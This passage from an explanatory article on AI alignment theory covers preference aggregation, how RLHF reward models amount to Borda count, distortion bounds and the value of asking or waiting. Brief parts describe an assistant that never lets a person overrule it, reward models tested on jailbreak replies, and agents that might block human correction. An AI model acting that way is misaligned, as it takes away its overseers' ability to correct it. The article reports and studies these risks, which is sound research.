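The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

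The proof uses a version of the third premise that also covers indifference, so if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the system is too. The system's utility for a prospect can then depend only on the individuals' utilities for it. Because expected utility is linear in probabilities for both the people and the system, this dependence must also be linear. The system's utility is therefore a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect how it ranks prospects.

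The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we multiply one person's utility by ten and divide their weight by ten, the sum is unchanged, so choosing the weights raises the scale problem again. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone who has an equal chance of being any member of the group. This argument deliberately turns the coachload back into one uncertain traveller, but it still requires a common unit of utility for the people the traveller might become.

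The premise about shared probabilities is easy to overlook. Suppose half the group love snow and think there is a 90% chance of it, while the other half love sunshine and think there is a 90% chance of that. Everyone values a trip to the hills at 10 in their preferred weather and −20 otherwise, so everyone expects 7 from it and prefers it to a trip to town, which they value at 3. But in either weather, half of them get 10 and half get −20, an average of −5, so a system that follows their unanimous preference chooses the option with the lower average.

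In 1967, Peter Diamond, also an economist, objected to the second premise. If two people want something that only one can have, we could give it to the first person outright or toss a coin. With equal weights, the two methods have the same expected total, so a Harsanyi-style system ranks them equally. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. If he is right, a fair society's preferences violate the independence axiom, under which a lottery between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either.

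Defenders of the theorem can reply that fairness belongs in the description of the outcomes. Losing a fair draw is different from being passed over, so the reward function can give them different values. This keeps the axioms, but they rule out very little if we can redescribe the outcomes whenever the axioms give an unwelcome result. A stronger reply concerns what happens after the toss. Once the first person has won, the choice is again between handing over the prize and tossing a coin. Someone who prefers tossing for its own sake seems to have a reason to keep tossing forever, unless they count the toss that has already taken place. Diamond's supporters say it obviously counts. An assistant built on their view would have to remember how it reached a decision as well as what the options are.

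### Options that the person can't rank

So far, each person has had a definite ranking that the assistant didn't know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that sometimes there is no complete ranking to know. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good, which the researchers call a preferential gap. A small bonus can help distinguish a gap from a tie. If the two options were tied, an extra €100 for moving would decide the choice, but in a gap it may make no difference.

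A utility function gives every option a number, so any two options are either tied or ranked. It can't represent a pair that someone has neither ranked nor judged equal. It also doesn't record why someone accepted a trade-off, which makes it hard to predict how they would judge an unfamiliar one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that an AI system with a complete ranking could steer people towards particular careers or ways of life before they had formed any preference between them. They accept a single reward function for narrower tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, such as travel planning. Their objection therefore probably doesn't apply to the holiday assistant, but it does apply to an assistant that advises on emigration.

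Benavoli and colleagues show how forced choices can mislead an assistant. They model a person who has two utility functions, perhaps one for freedom and one for security. When someone forces her to choose, she combines them using a weight that varies a little each time around its usual value $t$. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the advantages of option $x$ over option $y$ on the two values. The probability that she picks $x$ is approximately

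$$\Phi\left(\frac{t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right)$$

where $\tau$ measures how much the weight varies and $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. Take $t = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$. If $x$ is better by 0.5 on both values, she always picks it. If it is better by 4 on freedom and worse by 3 on security, the average advantage is still 0.5, but she picks it only about 76% of the time.

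An assistant that models a person with a single utility function will interpret reversals in her preferences as mistakes. In one version of the assistance game, an assistant that believes the person makes mistakes and is certain of its estimate of her preferences never lets her overrule it. Benavoli and colleagues describe current methods of aligning AI with human preferences as "flawed from the start", because people asked to compare answers usually have no way to mark two of them as incomparable.

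Their solution is to let people say so. The assistant then learns a separate utility function for each value and ranks one action above another only when it dominates on those values. They prove that if the person is rational, no other action dominates deferring to her. This is weaker than their result for a single utility function, where deferring to a rational person was always optimal for an uncertain assistant. When values conflict, several actions may be undominated, and the theory gives no way to choose among them.

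Expected-utility theorists have a well-known argument against incomplete preferences, the money pump. Suppose someone can't rank a mountain trip against a sea trip, but prefers the mountain trip with free breakfast to the same trip without it. She starts with the mountain trip with breakfast, swaps it for the sea trip, then swaps that for the mountain trip without breakfast. She had no objection to either swap, but she ends up with a trip she likes less than the one she started with. Gustafsson uses an argument of this kind to defend complete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite replies by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen: she can refuse any option that is worse than one she previously gave up. Her choices then depend on her history, which Gustafsson's principles of rationality rule out.

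There's a more practical argument for fixed weights. Suppose an assistant gives up three units of freedom for one of security on Monday, and three of security for one of freedom on Tuesday. It has lost two units of each, which using the same weight on both days would have prevented. The theorist can add that if nobody knows the right weight, the assistant should assign probabilities to the possible weights and average over them, as it does with everything else it is uncertain about.

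That last step assumes there is a right weight to find. If the person's weight is unknown, asking her will help. If she has a real gap in her preferences, she may give one answer today and another tomorrow, and the assistant would be wrong to treat the average of her answers as what she wanted all along. It can explain the two options and let her choose, which requires no weight. If she tells it to decide for her, it has to trade freedom against security, and the Monday and Tuesday example is a good reason to do so consistently.

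## What do reward models trained on many people really average?

Under Harsanyi's premises, a system that serves a group should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. RLHF also turns many people's judgements into one reward function, but that function generally isn't a sum of this kind, even with unlimited data. An answer's score depends on how often people pick it over other answers, which can differ a lot from how much they value it on average. RLHF goes wrong here by maximising something other than the average, because it relies on a false assumption about how the comparisons came about.

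### One model for everyone

To turn people's comparisons into scores, developers usually fit a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, each answer has a reward $r$, and the probability that a person prefers $x$ to $y$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Boltzmann model for a choice between two options, with $\beta$ absorbed into the rewards. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most likely. If $x_i$ is the answer that won comparison $i$ and $y_i$ is the one that lost, it maximises

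$$\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(x_i) - r(y_i)\big)$$

This formula doesn't record who made each comparison, so it treats a thousand people who disagree as one person who keeps changing their mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context".

This would work well if everyone had the same utilities. The logistic curve $\sigma$ flattens as the gap in utility between two options grows. A gap of 2 gives the higher-utility option an 88% chance of winning, and doubling the gap to 4 raises that only to 98%. The fit can undo this flattening for one person, but with many people it uses only the average of their flattened preferences. Undoing the flattening of that average doesn't recover the average of their original utility gaps.

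Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, but the students who need it benefit enormously. Suppose that a fifth of users value the grant information at 1 and other content at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and other content at 0.1. The grant information has the higher average utility, 0.2 against 0.08. If each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with utilities multiplied by $\beta = 6$, low-income users pick the grant information 99.8% of the time and the others pick it 35% of the time, so it wins only 48% of all comparisons. Greater need among the low-income students would barely raise that share, because they already pick the grant information almost every time. The reward model therefore scores it below the other content,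 and training removes it.

Even when people disagree, the learned ranking can match the ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for each option. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because the strong feelings all concern one option.

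### Borda count

They also worked out what the reward model ranks by in general. If developers compare every pair of options equally often, the best-fitting rewards satisfy an equation for each option $a$:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

where $p(a,c)$ is the share of people who chose $a$ over $c$. The fit has to match each option's total wins, but not the result of every pairing. Since an option's predicted wins rise with its reward, options with more total wins get higher rewards. Ranking options by their average win rate is a well-known voting rule called *Borda count*. RLHF therefore uses a particular voting rule, as An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out, even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

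Borda count can reject a good compromise. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) gives an example that also works with three travellers who must share a trip. Each traveller gives an option one Borda point for every option they rank below it.

| Trip | Traveller 1 | Traveller 2 | Traveller 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
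| Town | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Sea | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An assistant that acted on the average would book the town, but one trained on these travellers' comparisons would book the mountains. The comparisons show that travellers 1 and 2 prefer the mountains to the town, but not that the difference is tiny.

The error can also go the other way. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option $a$ at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Option $b$ is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the others, and option $c$ is worth 2 to everyone. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pairing the majority prefers the option with the higher average. But $b$ has a higher Borda count than $a$, 0.60 against 0.57, because 90% of people prefer it to $c$. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these pairwise preferences gives rewards of about 1.03 for $a$, 1.17 for $b$ and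 0 for $c$. The fitted model predicts that 54% of people would choose $b$ over $a$, but 60% choose $a$.

Options that nobody would book can also change the result. If the travel agent adds two more towns, and everyone likes each one slightly less than the town before it, the original town beats the mountains by nine points to eight. People can also gain by lying. With the original three trips, traveller 3 could claim to like the town best, tying it with the mountains. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a proposed defence, a learner that takes the median of several fitted models so that annotators gain little by misreporting their preferences.

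Siththaranjan and colleagues show that even a cleverer method can't always recover the average from the same data, at least if each person reliably picks the option they value more. Suppose one option is worth 0 to everyone, and the other is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the rest. The second option's average value is 1. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, the average would be −1, but people would make the same choices.

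The problem can arise even when people agree. Zhao and colleagues' original example has one set of utilities and three queries that a model can't tell apart, so it must answer them all the same way. They model later training as learning which of a model's existing skills to apply to which query. They prove that, for any starting model and any training method based on comparisons, there is some objective for which the result is worse than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of skills. This is true even with unlimited comparisons that contain no mistakes.

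Developers could ask for ratings instead, since a model fitted to ratings by least squares tends towards their mean. But the raters would have to mean the same thing by 7 out of 10, so the scale problem remains.

### How much can a population lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage. In its model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every option and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. The paper calls $\beta$ a temperature, although a higher $\beta$ makes choices less noisy. At a $\beta$ of about 4.6, a user picks an option with utility 0 over one with utility 1 about 1% of the time.

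*Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A method with a distortion of 1 is perfect, and one with a distortion of 2 may deliver only half of what was possible. (The ratio takes for granted both a common scale and a meaningful zero.)

Noise helps here, because people's mistakes carry some information about how strong their preferences are. But if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

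$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ unless $\beta$ is small.

The chatbot example shows where this limit comes from. At $\beta = 5$ rather than 6, the grant information wins almost exactly half its comparisons, although its average utility is 2.5 times that of the other content. Suppose there are a hundred possible topics, one worth 1 to the minority and nothing to everyone else, and the others each worth 0.1 to the majority and nothing to the minority. Every pairing comes out at about 50–50, so it is almost impossible to tell from the data which topic the minority values, and a method can do little better than guess. The formula gives a limit of 2.53 at this $\beta$, just above the example's ratio of 2.5.

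If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle look for patterns in that person's choices. Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any rule that rarely picks an option that loses to every other option in head-to-head votes. This includes RLHF and the main alternative they study.

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed this alternative, called *Nash learning from human feedback*. It learns how often people prefer one answer to another, instead of giving each answer a score. It then sets up a game between two players, each of whom chooses a probability distribution over answers and tries to win the comparison. The trained model plays the equilibrium strategy, so it wins at least half the time, on average over users, against any other distribution. When no single answer can do this, the model mixes several. Voting theorists call this rule *maximal lotteries*.

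Nash learning matches the limit exactly, and the proof is short. Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve using two straight lines, one with slope $L = 1/4$ (its slope at zero) and one with slope $\ell = (\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12)/\beta$ (its average slope between 0 and $\beta$). Write $\bar u_N$ for the average utility of the Nash policy and $\bar u^*$ for that of the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons against the best one, so

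$$0 \le P(\text{Nash beats best}) - \tfrac12 \le \beta\,(L\,\bar u_N - \ell\,\bar u^*)$$

and therefore $\bar u^*/\bar u_N \le L/\ell$, which is the expression above. At $\beta = 4.6$ it equals about 2.34, so the Nash policy always delivers at least 43% of the achievable average. The authors consider this quite reasonable for a worst case.

RLHF does worse. If nothing limits how far training can move the model, the model always ends up giving the Borda winner. Its distortion is then at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, and at most the square of the Nash figure (an upper bound of about 5.5 at $\beta = 4.6$). Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous chatbots, rely on the same Bradley-Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues warn that the top-ranked chatbot could be much less useful on average than one ranked below it.

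### What a limit on drift does

In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, the reference model. They measure this with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which becomes large when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model almost never gave. Under this limit, Nash learning still guarantees a distortion of at most about $\beta/2$, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

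Gölz and colleagues prove this with three answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. In a version with $\beta = 10$, one person in 5,000 values $b$ at 1 and $a$ and $c$ at 0. Everyone else values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0. The average utility of $a$ is about 500 times that of $b$. Suppose $c$ appears in the comparison data 100,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$, so that $a$ and $b$ almost always face $c$. Both nearly always lose, but $b$ wins slightly more often (0.025% of the time, against 0.022% for $a$) because its few supporters almost always choose it. The reward model therefore scores $b$ above $a$. In a direct comparison, 73% of choices would favour $a$, but the data contain so few of these comparisons that they barely affect the fit.

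This does no harm if the model can output $c$, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference model almost never outputs $c$ and is equally likely to output $a$ or $b$. The drift limit then rules out $c$ but allows either $a$ or $b$, so RLHF picks $b$. At $\beta = 4.6$, with a minority of about 3.4%, the same construction makes $b$ about six times worse than $a$. If the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently, the distortion has no upper bound, whatever the value of $\beta$.

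The exponential result depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match, which is closer to the practice of sampling the compared answers from the model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, focuses on this mismatch and analyses RLHF with clipped rewards. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", and Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The exponential bound is therefore better evidence that the choice of comparisons matters than that deployed chatbots are exponentially bad.

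### Learning that people disagree

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits several alternatives to standard RLHF with making the voting rule explicit, but cautions that some of this work isn't yet settled practice. One option is to keep the usual data and have the reward model represent disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' *distributional preference learning* gives each answer a distribution of scores. In one version the distribution is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the model learns both from the probability that $a$ beats $b$:

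$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. In another version, the model spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. The spread doesn't shrink to zero with more data, because it represents disagreement and not a shortage of evidence.

To test this, they used a public dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the less harmful one. The prompts revealed which standard applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B reward models on the mixture and tested them on 187 pairs of replies, each with one safe reply and one harmful one. The replies were to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. They also checked how often the models agreed with people about which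 reply to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

A distribution for each answer still doesn't record who disagrees with whom. Suppose half of a tour group loves mountains and the other half loves the sea. A two-day tour could spend both days in the mountains, or one day in each place. Every day pleases half the group, so the distributions for individual days are identical. But two days in the mountains please the same people twice, while one day in each place gives everyone a good day. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. They instead learn a set of complete reward functions, hoping to include one for each group without knowing who belongs to which.

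Their method starts with a random collection of candidate reward functions. It shuffles the comparisons and goes through them in order, keeping only the candidates that rank each pair correctly. If none of the remaining candidates ranks a pair correctly, they all stay. The last remaining candidate joins the next generation, and the method reshuffles the comparisons to select another. Comparisons that come early in a shuffle get priority, so different shuffles favour different groups. The method then adds small random changes to the selected candidates and repeats the process. The goal is to find candidates that are *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other candidate satisfies all the same comparisons and more.

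Here is how both approaches did on the jailbreak test. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful reply higher.

| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over ten scores, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over ten scores, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Pareto-optimal set, using the mean | 17.6% | 66.1% |
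| Pareto-optimal set, using the 10th percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

Learning the distribution worsened the results until the researchers also changed the decision rule to judge each reply by the low end of its distribution. The two best results differ by only three pairs of replies. The tests also covered only reward models, not chatbots trained on them.

The Pareto method takes less than an hour on one graphics processor because it adjusts only the last layer of an existing reward model. It makes random changes to that layer, whereas most training uses gradients, and its candidates are Pareto-optimal only relative to the others it has tried. Someone also has to choose which reward model from the set to use. In a simple synthetic test, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose one for each group using a sample of that group's comparisons about 2% of the size of the training set.

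### Serving people differently

Nash learning changes the rule for combining preferences but still gives everyone the same distribution of answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, on a text-summarisation task, a Nash-trained model won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. The optimisation problem is harder, because training has to find an equilibrium between two opponents, whereas RLHF only has to seek a high score. The guarantee also concerns the population as a whole, so a small group may still do badly.

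An assistant can do better if it knows something about its users. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. A user may belong to several groups, such as parents and people who work from home, but can receive only one distribution of answers, so the method combines the distributions it has learned for those groups. With enough data, it achieves the same distortion limit of about $\beta/2$ within every group at once. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer that the drift limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

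They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. The learner saw one simulated comparison per person in the training set, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure how satisfied each of six overlapping groups would be. The method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving the coffees at random. Nash learning was therefore worse for that group than no learning, even though it improved the population average. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were factually wrong. The worst-group figures were 1.07 for the group-based method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for choosing answers at random.

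The simulated users in these main tests always chose the option they had rated higher, which makes $\beta$ infinite, and the theory provides no guarantee in that case. At $\beta = 4$ the method kept its lead in the coffee study, 1.09 to 1.27. However, personalisation requires developers to choose the groups in advance and know each user's memberships during training and use, and small groups need more data overall. If membership is unrelated to what people want, the old limit of about $\beta/2$ still applies.

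An assistant that knows nothing about its users can offer several answers and let each person choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how often a user would like at least one of $k$ answers as much as whatever a rival model offers. The best possible guarantee is $k/(k+1)$, which is about 67% for two answers and 80% for four.

Sampling more answers from a Nash-trained model may not achieve this. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that Nash learning's developers argued it could produce more varied answers than reward-based training. But if 51% of users prefer one answer to every alternative, Nash learning without a drift limit gives that answer every time, so the other 49% gain nothing from extra samples.

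Cai and Zheng change the game to reward the model for varying its answers. Each of $k+1$ players offers one answer and tries to beat the best of the others' answers. Suppose they all use the same equilibrium strategy. By symmetry, each wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time, and because the strategy is an equilibrium, no rival strategy can do better against the other $k$ players. Those $k$ players' answers together therefore satisfy the user at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time.

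Offering several answers gives users more to read, and it works only if each user can take a different one, so it doesn't suit a coach party that has to make one choice together. Training is also harder, because there is no general proof that the usual self-play methods reach an equilibrium with more than two players. A policy trained to offer four answers guarantees 80% if the user sees all four, but only 20% if the user sees just one.

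## When should the assistant ask or wait before it acts?

If users can pick from four answers, the assistant doesn't need to find out which one they want. It does need to find out before booking a holiday, because the person can go on only one trip. An assistant that acts on the average never asks, because it ignores what it could still learn. At 50% belief in A, this lowers its expected reward by 6 points.

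### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much expected reward rises if the assistant learns something before it acts. Let $V(b)$ be the expected reward of the best action under belief $b$. If the assistant asks a question and hears the answer $y$, its belief changes to $b_y$ and it picks the best action for that new belief. The question is therefore worth

$$\sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

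This is never negative. Imagine an assistant that asks, then does what it would have done anyway. Its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average out to its present belief, so this stubborn plan still has an expected reward of $V(b)$. An assistant that listens can do the same thing, or switch when the answer makes another action look better. Writing $\mathbb{E}_b[r(a)]$ for the expected reward of action $a$ under belief $b$,

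$$\sum_y P(y)\max_a \mathbb{E}_{b_y}[r(a)] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_y P(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{b_y}[r(a)] = V(b)$$

Asking helps only when the answer leads the assistant to change the booking. A question that could not change the booking therefore has no value, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the person.

In the holiday example, a true answer always leads to a trip worth 10. If the assistant is 50% sure of A, its best booking without asking is the town, with an expected value of 3, so the answer is worth 7. If it is 90% sure, its best booking is the mountains, with an expected value of 7, so the answer is worth 3. When its belief $p$ in A is above 23/30, the answer is worth $30(1-p)$, which falls to 1 at $p = 29/30$. If asking lowers the trip's value by 1, the assistant should book the mountains without asking once it is about 97% sure of A.

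People sometimes give vague or careless answers. Here is what an answer is worth to an assistant that starts at 50%, depending on how often such answers are right:

| Answer is right | Belief in A after hearing "mountains" | Best booking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 100% | Mountains | 7 |
| 90% | 90% | Mountains | 4 |
| 80% | 80% | Mountains | 1 |
| 75% | 75% | Town | 0 |

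In the last row, the answer makes the assistant much surer of what the person wants, but not sure enough to pass the 77% threshold for booking the mountains. Two independent answers of this quality would raise its expected reward from 3 to 5.5, because they agree 62.5% of the time and then give the assistant 90% confidence in one of the trips. An assistant that looks only one question ahead would never start asking. One that uses full Bayesian planning would, because two answers still leave an expected reward of 3.5 after subtracting 1 for each.

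### Free information

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published the argument above as a proof that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximises it. Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) traces the argument to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, which later appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Graves's *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* extends the result to evidence that shifts someone's probabilities without making anything certain, such as a reply the assistant only half understood.

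The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes the theorem's usual conclusion as "clearly false" and looks for unstated assumptions in the proof. One assumption is that learning something doesn't change what the actions are worth. If the holiday is meant to be a surprise, asking the person where they want to go spoils it, even if the question takes no time. The theorem also assumes precise probabilities, and *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that an agent following some rules for imprecise beliefs can refuse free information.

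Good's result also concerns expected utility under the assistant's own belief, so an honest but misleading clue can still lead to a worse trip. If the assistant misjudges how reliable its clues are, it may do worse on average by listening to them because of that error in its belief.

### Non-refundable bookings

Sometimes the assistant can't ask, but it will learn the answer if it waits. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, the economist Henry (1974) studied this situation for decisions that would destroy something irreplaceable, such as building a ring road around Paris through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their means make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

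Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher reached a similar result in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, goes back over their model, in which a planner can develop a piece of land now or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent, and the planner will learn the later benefits of both uses before the second decision. Let $D$ and $P$ be the later benefits of developing and preserving. Leaving aside the first period's benefits, preserving the land now is worth

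$$\mathbb{E}[\max(D, P)]$$

If the planner uses only the means, waiting appears to be worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[D], \mathbb{E}[P])$, which is never more than its true value. Developing now has the same value in both calculations, because it leaves nothing to decide later. Using the means can therefore bias the planner toward developing now, but never toward waiting. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" have used the means anyway.

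The same thing can happen with a holiday. Suppose the assistant is 90% confident in A and can't reach the person until next month. An early-booking discount worth 2 on a non-refundable mountain trip ends today.

| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Book the mountains today | 9 |
| Wait, then book without using the person's answer | 7 |
| Wait, then book what the person wants | 10 |

An assistant acting on the average compares a value of 9 for booking today with 7 for waiting, so it books today. An assistant using full Bayesian planning compares 9 with 10, so it waits. It would need a discount worth more than 3 to give up the chance to learn, whereas the first assistant would give it up for any discount.

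Arrow and Fisher called the gap between the last two rows *quasi-option value*. Here it is 3, which is how much next month's answer is worth to an assistant that hasn't yet committed. They added "quasi" because environmental economists already used "option value" for something that depends on risk aversion, which plays no part here. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later measured how much an investor gains from being allowed to postpone a decision. Fisher argues that their measure is formally equivalent to his, but the two agree only if the planner would have waited even without expecting to learn. In the holiday example, an assistant gets 9 if it must decide today and 10 if it may postpone, so being allowed to postpone is worth only 1. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* prefers the narrower measure and notes that it can be smaller.

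A booking can also be partly reversible. If the discounted trip had a cancellation fee of 2, the assistant should book it today and cancel if the person turns out to want the sea, for an expected reward of 11.6. Waiting can be irreversible too. If the mountain trip sold out before next month, the assistant would have to book the town for a person who wanted the mountains. Waiting is therefore the better plan only if the chance of a sell-out is below about 16%. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming.

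Few studies have measured how large these values are. The OECD describes one on Costa Rican forests, in which quasi-option value strengthened the case for conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. In another, 158 people answered questions about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, and they valued a year's delay to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. That sample was small, but the two results give little reason to expect one typical size.

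### When commitment comes in degrees

Henry's argument is simple because a full commitment leaves no later choices that new information could improve. If the assistant can commit partly, new information may still be useful after the commitment, perhaps even more useful.

The prospect of learning can lead the assistant to spend more money that it can't get back. Suppose it can buy a non-refundable rail pass for 1, which adds 2 to a trip to the mountains or the sea and nothing to a trip to the town. At 50% belief, if it expects no answer, it books the town and has no use for the pass. If it knows an answer is coming, it will end up booking the mountains or the sea, so it should buy the pass now and get 11 instead of 10.

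*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) restates a general condition that Larry Epstein gave in 1980 for choices that can take any value in a range. Let $J(x, \xi)$ be the best expected later reward after a first choice $x$, when the later belief is $\xi$. Better information never lowers the best first choice if the slope of $J$ with respect to $x$ is convex in $\xi$, and never raises it if the slope is concave. In the convex case, better information spreads out the beliefs the planner might come to hold, which raises the average slope and makes an extra unit of $x$ more valuable.

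In one of Epstein's examples, a firm buys machines before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price makes the firm spend less on machines if labour can easily replace them, and more if it can't. Epstein concluded that the *irreversibility effect*, the tendency to commit less when one expects to learn more, fails whenever later rewards depend directly on the earlier choice.

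Narain and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. They define the effect in terms of flexibility: it holds if better information moves the first choice closer to the option that leaves the most room to choose later, which need not be the cheapest. Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont had presented one condition as necessary, but Narain and colleagues alter the accompanying numerical example so that the condition fails and the effect still holds. Real exceptions remain, though Narain and colleagues consider them special and probably unimportant in practice. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect fails when people are very unwilling to trade enjoyment now for enjoyment later. It holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

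So instead of always committing to as little as possible, an assistant has to work out whether a commitment would make the coming answer less useful, as a non-refundable ticket does, or more useful, as the rail pass does.

### Paying to keep options open

The person may also take a long time to reply. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models an agent that gets no evidence about its reward function until a random moment, when the person reveals it completely. The paper compares the agent to a taxi driver without a passenger, who waits somewhere convenient for many possible journeys.

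If the person has the same chance $p$ of revealing the reward function at every step, the agent should act until then as if its reward for being in state $s$ were

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar r(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_r(s)\big]$$

and discount the future by an extra factor of $1-p$. Here $\bar r$ is the mean reward, and $V^*_r(s)$ is the most the agent could achieve from $s$ if it knew that the true reward function was $r$. The first term rewards doing well under today's belief, and the second rewards being well placed for whatever the person turns out to want. If the person will never reply, $p$ is zero and only the mean reward is left.

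Suppose the assistant can reserve places on both trips, which reduces the reward by 0.5 a day, and the person has a one-in-ten chance of replying each day. The wait lasts ten days on average, so waiting has an expected reward of $10 - 5 = 5$. At 50% belief in A, this beats booking the town, which has an expected reward of 3. At 90%, the assistant should book the mountains, which has an expected reward of 7. Since the chance of a reply is the same every day, an assistant that is right to wait on the first day is right to keep waiting. If the chance were one in twenty, waiting would reduce the reward by 10 on average, and the assistant should book straight away at either belief.

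Turner and colleagues tested this way of scoring behaviour in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner on its way to a goal. In the other, it could bump into a person. They compared an agent that was rewarded only for reaching the goal with one that was also penalised for changing its ability to achieve various random goals. After ten steps, they revealed the true reward function and calculated how well each agent could do from the state it had reached.

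With 1,000 random reward functions, the penalised agent scored higher than the unpenalised agent in 78% of cases in the crate world but only 49% in the other world. Turner and colleagues are unsure why. The penalised agent did much better in both worlds when the true reward function rewarded reaching the goal without causing the damage, although earlier researchers had designed the penalty with those cases in mind. When that reward function was reversed, the penalised agent did only slightly worse than the unpenalised one.

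An agent that keeps its own options open may still limit the person's. Turner and colleagues warn that such an agent might prevent people from correcting it. Their model leaves out this danger because it assumes the agent will receive the true reward function no matter what it does. The off-switch game removes that assumption by letting the agent block a correction.

### Do language models ask when they should?

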